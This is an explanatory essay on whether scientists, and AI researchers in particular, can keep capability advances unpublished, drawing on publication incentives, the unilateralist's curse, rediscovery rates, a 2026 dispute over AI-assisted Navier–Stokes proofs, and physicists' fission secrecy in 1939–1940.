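# Can research communities sustain voluntary restraint on publishing capability advances?

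## What does it mean to hold back a capability advance?

Voluntary restraint in science means holding back a result, or the work that would produce it, without a legal duty to do so. Researchers usually do this because they fear that someone else could use their findings to do harm. Physicists tried and failed to withhold nuclear fission research in 1939, then succeeded in 1940. Cryptographers, biologists and software security researchers have since tried their own versions, and AI researchers began doing so in 2019. In AI, restraint is hardest for methods that make models cheaper to train, because they seem harmless. Any developer who reads about such a method can build a given system with less money and fewer chips. Nobody knows yet whether a research community could keep these methods out of circulation for long, but the older cases are the best evidence available.

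### Capability advances and efficiency gains

A capability advance is a result that lets people do something they could not do before, or do it with much less money or effort. The second kind counts because it can change who is able to act, even when nothing is new in principle. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of computer-generated faces. Experts had been able to make fairly good ones for well over a year before websites let anyone produce them instantly. After that, a person setting up a fake account no longer had to use a real photograph, which an image search might trace.

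Much of the cost of AI is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or chips. An algorithmic efficiency gain is an improvement in methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^24 operations to train a model that scores 80 per cent on a test. One of its researchers then finds a better training method, and the next model reaches 80 per cent with half as many operations, 5 × 10^23. A university group that has enough compute only for the smaller run can now match the laboratory's old model if it knows the method. The laboratory can still use the full 10^24 operations and score above 80 per cent.

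Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget, p is the resulting performance and f is the state of the methods. When f improves, the same b yields a higher p. They call reaching the old score with less compute an access effect, and getting a better score with the same compute a performance effect. They also distinguish performance, a measured number such as a test score, from capability, which is what a model can do for someone in the real world. Performance tends to rise smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly. So the researcher in the example knows how many operations the method saves but may have little idea what the extra performance will let people do, which makes it hard to withhold only the dangerous results.

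Algorithmic efficiency improves quickly. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, later estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the same capability takes around six times less training compute each year, a halving in under five months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes some of what people call algorithmic progress to better training data. A developer guarding its efficiency gains may therefore have a dataset to protect as well as an idea.

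These averages obscure how much a gain depends on the scale of training. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed for very small training runs by a factor of about 7.9, compared with an older type of network. The saving was much greater at the scale of 2023's large models, and 72 per cent of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A method that halves compute in a small experiment may save much more or much less at full scale, so someone deciding whether to publish it has to guess how big the advance is.

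It is also hard to set a threshold for holding work back, because research can advance so gradually that nobody can say where the dangerous part begins. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the slow drip problem. Efficiency gains make it worse because they compound. Fourteen separate improvements that each save 5 per cent together save slightly more than half, but no sensible reviewer would stop any one of the papers.

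### Forms of restraint

Researchers can usually limit publication without withholding a result entirely. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the options by what a researcher releases, when, and to whom. Most forms of restraint that scientists have tried fit this scheme, and they range roughly from weak to strong.

Delay is the mildest way to hold back an advance. The researcher still publishes everything, but waits until a fixed date, until a periodic review of the risks supports release, or until an outside event, such as another group publishing the same thing, makes waiting pointless. Coordinated disclosure, the custom among people who find security flaws, uses delay to allow time for a fix. Those who can fix the flaw hear of it first, and the public hears after an agreed interval. Staged release applies the idea to AI models. The developer releases a weak version, watches for misuse, and then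 releases stronger ones.

Redaction means publishing with parts missing. In AI, the missing part might be the code, the training data, some of the detail in the paper, or the trained parameters, which people need to run the model themselves. A model whose parameters anyone can download and run is called an open-weight model. What to withhold depends on who the researcher is worried about. A prankster with no training needs finished software, so withholding the software may be enough. A skilled team can work from a description. Other people need only learn that the technology could help them, a risk Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard. Redaction looks weak against the spread of efficiency gains because the readers who matter are other AI developers, whose expert staff may need only a one-paragraph description.

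A researcher can instead send the whole result to a closed list of people. Some groups build up a circle of trusted colleagues who share a repository, and others consider requests one at a time. Someone has to vet the recipients. When Ovadya and Whittlestone looked in 2019 at how AI researchers checked the people who asked them for models, the check was often an ad hoc Google search.

Prepublication review is a procedure that can end in any of the other outcomes. The author sends the paper to a committee or an agency, which may ask for changes, a delay or suppression. It ranks above a closed list because the author gives up some control before knowing the decision. People also use the term more loosely. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked about "a strong norm or policy" of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing,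 which a laboratory could have without giving anyone the power to stop a paper. Google's stated policy in 2019 was to review its research for potential abuse before releasing it, so the reviewer was the author's own employer.

Full withholding means that a result stays with those who found it. For example, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods. Even this was not complete silence, because the disclosure told others that weaknesses exist. However, the companies did not name the affected algorithms, so others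 would still have to work out where to look.

The most far-reaching form of restraint is a moratorium, in which researchers agree to stop a class of experiments for a time, so that there is no result to leak or steal. They also forgo whatever the experiments would have taught them, including how to defend against the danger. And they have to define the class, which is hard in a field of general-purpose methods. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem when they tried to specify which uses of compute a limit on AI progress should count. They wanted a definition that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and chose to count too much rather than too little.

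### Safety, commerce and the law

An unpublished result looks the same to outsiders whatever the reason for withholding it. A researcher may be withholding it for fear of misuse, even though publishing it would be legal. A company may be keeping a method from its rivals and using employment contracts to bind its staff to secrecy. A government may have classified the work, which makes disclosure a crime.

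In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane treats all of these as examples of a "knowledge-control regime". The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner coined this term for any arrangement that assigns rights and duties over knowledge, including informal customs as well as patents and military classification. The term is useful because it focuses attention on who may do what with a result and who has the standing to object, rather than on motives, which outsiders can rarely check.

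To tell the cases apart, it also helps to ask what would end the secrecy and who is told about the result in the meantime. Restraint for safety should end when the danger does, because a fix exists or because the method is already common knowledge. Commercial secrecy ends when the method is no longer worth money, and classification ends when an official lifts it. A laboratory worried about misuse has reason to tell a government, and perhaps even a competitor, while a laboratory protecting its lead has strong reason not to.

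Frontier labs normally keep secrets for commercial reasons, but a concern for safety led two of them to publish more than they otherwise would have. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He gave safety as his reason and acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's figures and noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan, 2026).

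Observers have long worried that safety could become a pretext for secrecy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that "alternative release strategies" could become a loophole for interested parties to suppress inconvenient findings. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, feared that labs might cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves, and pointed out that researchers were already leaving out models, data and code for practical and commercial reasons. An unpublished method at a frontier lab is therefore not necessarily evidence that a norm of restraint is working. A trade secret slows rivals just as well as restraint does, but the motive strongly affects how long the secrecy lasts, because a company that withholds a method for profit will publish it when publishing becomes more profitable.

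Some restraint is voluntary but still heavily involves the state. Anthropic and OpenAI mention no legal order behind their silence on the cryptographic weaknesses, but they describe "close consultation" with the US government on what to disclose and when.

### Why scientists publish

Scientists lose out by holding back results because publication is how they earn reputation and, indirectly, money. The sociologist Robert K. Merton set out the theory behind this in the late 1950s. As *The reward system of science* summarises his account, scientists share a few norms, including common ownership of findings (which Merton called "communism") and organised scepticism, and they earn recognition for living up to them. Once a finding is published, it belongs to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only the credit.

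Credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Sociologists infer this rule from the way scientists quarrel over dates when two of them make the same discovery. The rule penalizes researchers who withhold results. Suppose a researcher holds back a finding for a year, and another group makes the same finding through its own work, which is called independent rediscovery, and publishes it. The researcher who waited loses most of the credit to a group that was less careful.

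Careers also depend on publication. Shevlane describes how this works in AI, where the main outlets are a handful of large conferences. Employers advertise for candidates with first-author papers at these conferences, universities and company laboratories consider publications when deciding on promotion, and researchers plan their year around the submission deadlines. Funders look at publication lists too. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) counts the follow-up research that never happens among the costs of a delayed or missing paper, and notes that a career system built on long publication lists discourages caution about security.

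Scientists also publish to find out whether they are right. Other groups can rerun the experiment, look for mistakes and build on what holds up. Shevlane notes that sharing a trained model lets others verify that it performs as its makers say. A withheld result doesn't get this outside check, which an efficiency gain that seemed large in a small experiment would need. Cryptographers rely on outside checks more than most, because they trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

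All of this describes academic science. A company that makes money from its models can have an incentive not to publish, because publishing a good training method gives it to competitors. Individual researchers there may still want the paper for their careers. A norm against publishing efficiency gains would therefore require a real sacrifice from university researchers and rather little from the firms that do much of the research.

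### Comparing the cases

Four facts about any episode of restraint make it possible to set it beside another.

Coverage is the number of researchers who took part as a share of everyone able to produce the result, invited or not. If ten of the thirty laboratories that could do the work sign an agreement, it covers a third of them.

The length of a delay has to be judged against the time some other process takes. A ninety-day delay is plenty if a software company can repair a flaw in sixty. For an AI training method, the natural comparison is the diffusion lag, the time between one developer's first use of the method and its use by others, because restraint works only to the extent that it lengthens that lag. The historical record is probably skewed towards secrets that came out, because a secret that held completely left nothing for historians to find.

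How the restraint ended is more informative than the fact that it ended. A delay that expires on schedule, after the repair, has succeeded. Restraint can also end because another group rediscovers the result, a participant stops complying, the state makes secrecy compulsory, or the researchers decide that the danger was smaller than they feared.

Finally, agreements differ in what happens to a researcher who refuses. Sometimes nothing happens, or colleagues only disapprove. In other cases, an editor can reject the paper, a funder can withdraw a grant, or an employer can fire the researcher. If refusal can lead to prosecution, the restraint is no longer voluntary.

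These measures can be applied to a case still in progress, the cryptographic findings of December 2026. Coverage is limited to two companies. Both note that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and that each found weaknesses separately suggests that others could too. Outsiders cannot yet work out the duration, because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. The restraint could have a planned end, since newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses and the two companies intend to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Each company can enforce the restraint on its own staff and systems, but not on a researcher elsewhere who finds the same thing.

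## Why can one researcher undo an agreement not to publish?

An agreement not to publish fails for everyone as soon as one group that has the result publishes it. Most agreements are easier to break than to make. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how agreements form and dissolve, notes that a treaty or contract needs every party's signature to begin, while any one party can usually withdraw. A rule that nobody may leave without everyone's consent needs a court or other outside body to enforce it. Scientists who agree among themselves to keep quiet rarely have one, which is why the French physicist Frédéric Joliot could do so much damage in 1939 by refusing to keep quiet.

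Restraint is less likely to hold as the number of groups grows. Suppose each group independently holds back with probability 0.95. With 5 groups, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^5, or 77 per cent. With 50 groups it is 8 per cent, even though each group is just as responsible as before.

The race for credit makes such an agreement even more fragile. Suppose a group sincerely wants the result to stay secret. To use invented numbers, it values lasting secrecy at 10, publishing first at 4, and holding back only to see someone else publish at 0. The group should hold back if it thinks the chance that all the others will do so is above 40 per cent. If each of the others independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 81 per cent among 5 groups, so the group waits. Among 50 groups it is 8 per cent, so the group publishes, and so does every other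 group that reasons the same way.

### Honest mistakes are enough

Restraint can fail even if nobody cares about credit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and in which any one member can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. This is the unilateralist's curse.

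In their model, publishing a result has a true value V*, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each of N researchers estimates V* with a random error and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that any given researcher mistakes a harmful result for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

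If the true value of publishing a result is V* = −1 and researchers' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single researcher wrongly favours publishing 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50 per cent with four researchers and 82 per cent with ten. As the group grows, the average of their estimates becomes more accurate, but the most optimistic researcher decides whether the result is published, and the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it, and is known as the winner's curse.

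Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it because they judged that the benefit outweighed the help it might give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa.

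### Remedies for the curse, and their limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. Researchers could do this by sharing their data and reasoning until they agree, but when a result is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all. They may also not know who else has the result, and well-informed people often still disagree.

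A researcher can also correct for the curse without communicating with the others. If I am the only one who would publish, everyone else's reluctance is evidence that I have overrated the result. I should therefore judge its value on the assumption that my estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for results whose true values centre on zero and vary as much as the errors do. A lone researcher should publish anything with an estimated value above 0. With two researchers the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it rises to 1. This method requires a guess at how many other researchers there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations on values that rarely come as numbers. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* correctly stresses that the curse doesn't afflict agents who allow for their own fallibility, but this only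 helps if the most optimistic researcher is one of them.

Researchers can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. In the example with V* = −1, at least one of five researchers acting separately publishes the harmful result 58 per cent of the time, while a majority vote would release it only 3 per cent of the time. If they cannot vote, each can hold back unless they believe a majority would approve.

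Deciding who should vote on publication is hard. If only those able to produce the result can vote, the vote excludes people who never learned how because they thought the work too dangerous, and this biases it towards publication. Members may also ignore the outcome. Deferring to national law creates the same problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest.

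The more basic objection is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They concede that history may not favour conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. But they reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that scholars used to be so deferential that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may still conform enough instinctively to offset the curse. This seems doubtful in science, where prizes go to those who are original and first. The objection is also weaker for publication than for most decisions, because a researcher who withholds a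 method without good reason can usually publish it the next year, but can't take it back once it is published.

### Rediscovery puts a clock on secrecy

So far we have assumed that every group has the result from the start. More often, one group has it and the others may find it later. As a simple illustration, suppose N other groups each rediscover the result r times a year on average, and each rediscovery is published with probability q. Together they make N × r rediscoveries a year and publish a fraction q of them, so in this model the secret lasts 1/(N r q) years on average.

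Suppose each group rediscovers the result once every two years on average (r = 0.5) and publishes one rediscovery in ten (q = 0.1). The secret then lasts 5 years on average with 4 groups, but only about 10 weeks with 100. For 100 groups to keep it for 5 years on average, q would have to fall to 0.004, or one rediscovery in 250.

The formula overstates the risk of publication in small communities because it counts a new decision each time a group finds the result. If each group decides once and sticks to it, 4 groups have a 66 per cent chance of never publishing. For 100 groups, that chance is close to zero, and the expected wait before publication hardly changes.

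Both this model and the earlier sums assume that the groups act independently, but they read the same journals and train each other's students. Shared judgement can make restraint much more likely to hold. Suppose nine results in ten look plainly dangerous, and each of 50 groups withholds such a result with probability 0.995. The tenth looks harmless to many of them, and each withholds it with probability 0.545. The average probability is still 0.95, but all 50 groups now hold back 70 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent. An agreed standard for what counts as dangerous could therefore help more than a general appeal to be careful, provided the standard is right.

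Shared knowledge also makes groups more likely to find the same thing at the same time. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that scientists working far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Once the necessary tools and ideas exist and enough people are looking, a discovery becomes almost inevitable. In the model, r would then stay near zero for years and rise sharply for everyone at once.

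### How common is simultaneous discovery?

Merton wrote that scientists had independently made similar discoveries in thousands of recorded cases. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 in 1922. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which Merton even suggested that discoveries made by only one person are the exception that needs explaining.

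Lists of famous simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy's review *How common is independent discovery?*, on New Things Under the Sun, gathers studies that start from a whole population of results. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project, which suggests a risk of around 2.5 per cent per project. Hill and Stein found that for 2.9 per cent of the protein structures in a large database, separate teams had worked out the same structure at about the same time. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of successful American patent applications.

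If the risk of rediscovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else publishes an abandoned idea within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. Some ideas stay hidden that long. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. A risk of 2 to 3 per cent is far below the rate in the illustration, where 4 groups make two rediscoveries a year between them, because the illustration's r of 0.5 describes a race on a popular problem.

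The results most worth withholding are probably the ones that researchers are racing to find. New Things Under the Sun reports that the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that it stays unfound for 20 years is only 12 per cent. Results whose importance nobody foresaw are easier to keep secret, because few people are looking for them.

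Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, also found that rediscovery is very uneven. They took 12,564 influential papers and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier work. If discoveries were independent rare events, the group sizes should follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups hardly ever occur. Instead they found a long tail, both here and in three other datasets, including Merton's own 264 cases. Their method is indirect, since two papers can displace the same earlier work without making the same discovery. It can also miss real duplicates. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the index they rely on can hide a simultaneous discovery when one of the papers cites the other. Still, the long tail is good reason to distrust any single value of r.

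### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Most of this evidence predates AI systems that can do research, and a dispute in September 2026 suggests how much they could raise r. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, were working together on related problems and using AI heavily. Buckmaster dates their main result to 15 August, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. The result was a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that they spent weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form before outside events made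 them release the work far earlier than planned.

Those events began with a rumour, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. In roughly 50 hours, about 100 AI agents proved a blowup in the Euler equations without any outside force. About 10,000 agents then proved a blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, 88 hours after the effort started. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI announced this 12 hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own results.

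Buckmaster doubts that OpenAI got there unaided. He says almost nobody else was pursuing the smooth-force approach, and that he had put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer, though he also said he was not accusing anyone. He alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pushed to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory".

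OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. It points to significant differences between the proofs and recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. At first it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a later OpenAI statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system.

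Even on OpenAI's account, the two efforts were not independent. Quanta Magazine notes that both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI started because of the rumour. It didn't need to know any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's mathematics to decide that the problem was worth attacking. A third team released numerical evidence of an Euler blowup at the same time, which Tao (2026) called "completely independent", though it still lacked a rigorous proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge were holding back to work on presentation, not for safety, but a researcher who withholds a dangerous result runs the same risk for much longer. Live Science reports that Tao worries mathematicians will now stop sharing promising directions at all. That might slow competitors down, but it would also make it harder for a field to agree on what to withhold.

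### What would change the incentives?

A researcher who can prove when they found something has less to lose by waiting to publish. Structural biologists already submit finished protein structures to the Protein Data Bank, which records the date and usually keeps the structures confidential until publication. American patent law also used to reward the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first. Scientists who withhold a dangerous result could similarly deposit a sealed, dated copy. The deposit would show who had the result first, but not whether a later group had copied it, which is what Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about. Colleagues would also have to honour the date when they award jobs and prizes.

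Compensation could cover the remaining loss, which may be smaller than scientists fear. Hill and Stein found that researchers who finished their work but published second received about 20 per cent fewer citations. If waiting a year carries a 30 per cent risk of coming second, the expected loss is 6 per cent of citations. The penalty grows with the gap between the two papers, so a long delay would increase the loss. A funder would also need someone it trusted to judge work that nobody else could see.

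Groups that expect to work together for years have another reason to keep their word. Suppose a laboratory would gain 10 by breaking an agreement, but its partners would then shut it out of shared results worth 3 a year. If it expected the partnership to last five more years, it would give up 15 to gain 10. The threat of exclusion works only if the partners can tell a breach from an independent rediscovery by an outsider, and it fails when a single result is worth more than all the shared results the laboratory would lose.

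An agreement not to publish is easier to keep in a small group, whose members can identify each other and notice who has broken the agreement. But a field can't choose how many groups are able to find a result, which depends largely on cost. According to Live Science, OpenAI representatives said an effort like theirs would cost a customer $15 million. Few university departments could pay that, but more will be able to if the price falls.

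## How did physicists fail to keep fission results secret in 1939 and succeed in 1940?

Nuclear physicists tried to keep fission results secret in early 1939 and failed in about nine weeks. Their small numbers might have made secrecy easier. Only two laboratories, one in Paris and one in New York, were running the experiment that mattered most, and people in each had friends or correspondents in the other. American physicists tried again in 1940 through a committee that reviewed papers before publication, and some of the results stayed out of print until 1946. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed both attempts in *Scientists with a secret* from the physicists' letters, cables and later interviews.

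In nuclear fission, a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split frees enough neutrons to cause at least one more split, the reaction sustains itself. Such a chain reaction might drive a power station or, if it multiplied fast enough, a bomb. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost at once. In January 1939 nobody had yet shown that fission freed neutrons or measured how many.

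Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea before anyone knew of an element that would work, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought secrecy was contrary to science. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. They suspected, too, that he wanted to make money from his patents. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that people at the time saw Szilard as a kind of crank, perhaps accurately. This put him in a weak position to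 ask other physicists to give up publishing their results.

### The cable that never came

As soon as Szilard heard about fission, he wanted to contact the two people most likely to think of a chain reaction, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Italy for Columbia. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he then spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already discussed the possibility at a private meeting in Washington. When Fermi heard the proposal for secrecy, he said "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent wasn't remote if they might die of it.

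Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February that some scientists in New York were worried about bombs and might restrict publication, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about something else. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does free neutrons.

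The Columbia group had independently found the same thing and estimated that each fission freed about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to delay them.

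When news of Joliot's paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, since he would be sharing his results without seeing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the dean who headed Columbia's physics department.

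While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends finally cabled Halban on 31 March. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, signed the cable. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had found what first but delay printing until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

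The plan quickly won support. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, visiting from Denmark, doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb or that anyone could keep it from military experts, but he agreed to try. Laboratories in Washington and Illinois joined, as did John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper before publication.

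### Why Joliot refused

Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues also had practical objections. They expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and needed to be first with their discoveries to raise money for developing nuclear power. They doubted that copies of papers passed around four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions. Above all, they could not believe that everyone would observe an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American.

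An American news agency, Science Service, made things worse by wrongly reporting that a Washington group under Richard Roberts had already seen the neutrons that the French had just announced. Roberts had found a different and much less important kind, which radioactive fragments give off some seconds after fission. The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press already had the story. Szilard explained the mistake and said that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now.

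Only the Columbia group was running an experiment similar to the French one, but when the French made their decision, they thought scientists everywhere were working on the question, as Fermi's letter had implied. One laboratory was much more likely to stay silent than fifty would have been, especially since Columbia had already delayed its own papers. Learning that he had only one rival might have done more to persuade Joliot than another argument about Hitler, though he would still have objected to secrecy in principle.

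Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. Szilard later heard that this decision also rested on a mistake. Rabi had visited Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber the results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April, after a delay of about a month.

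A second French paper, published in *Nature* on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April. The French result may also have prompted letters to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

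Silence from Joliot would probably have delayed these programmes rather than prevented them. Ord notes that after news of fission spread, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found from the journals, newspapers and broadcasts of 1939 that it was common knowledge that a bomb had come closer. Physicists still thought it too distant to need much attention, but the French figure gave them something definite to take to a ministry.

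### The papers held back in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing much as before.

Szilard wanted the American government to step in. A letter he had drafted for Albert Einstein had helped persuade President Roosevelt to appoint a Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard told Briggs that physicists who were not yet established should not have to give up publication without compensation, and suggested a fund to supplement their salaries, but nothing came of the proposal. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

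By then Szilard had started withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations suggesting that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would work, and asked the editor not to print them until further notice. He also used the paper as leverage, planning to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In March Einstein passed on a warning that the paper would appear unless someone held it up. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

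Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile been measuring how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The kind of reactor they had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the only moderator that looked practical to them, and they found that it absorbed very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had let the Columbia papers be published in 1939, now asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

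In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. This was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. It proved much easier to obtain than the rare form of uranium used at Hiroshima, because chemists can separate it from uranium. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, falsely implying that there was an official policy, and Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his.

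Szilard could only persuade people who consulted him. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Making neptunium was the first step in the process Turner had described. McMillan and Abelson were interested in elements heavier than uranium and had not connected their work with fission, so they weren't defying anyone. The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain.

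### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, found a way to intercept such papers. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its research council he proposed that a committee review papers before journals printed them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account released days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. They may be describing different steps, since the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* reports that Breit made the proposal in the spring and the committee became formal in June.

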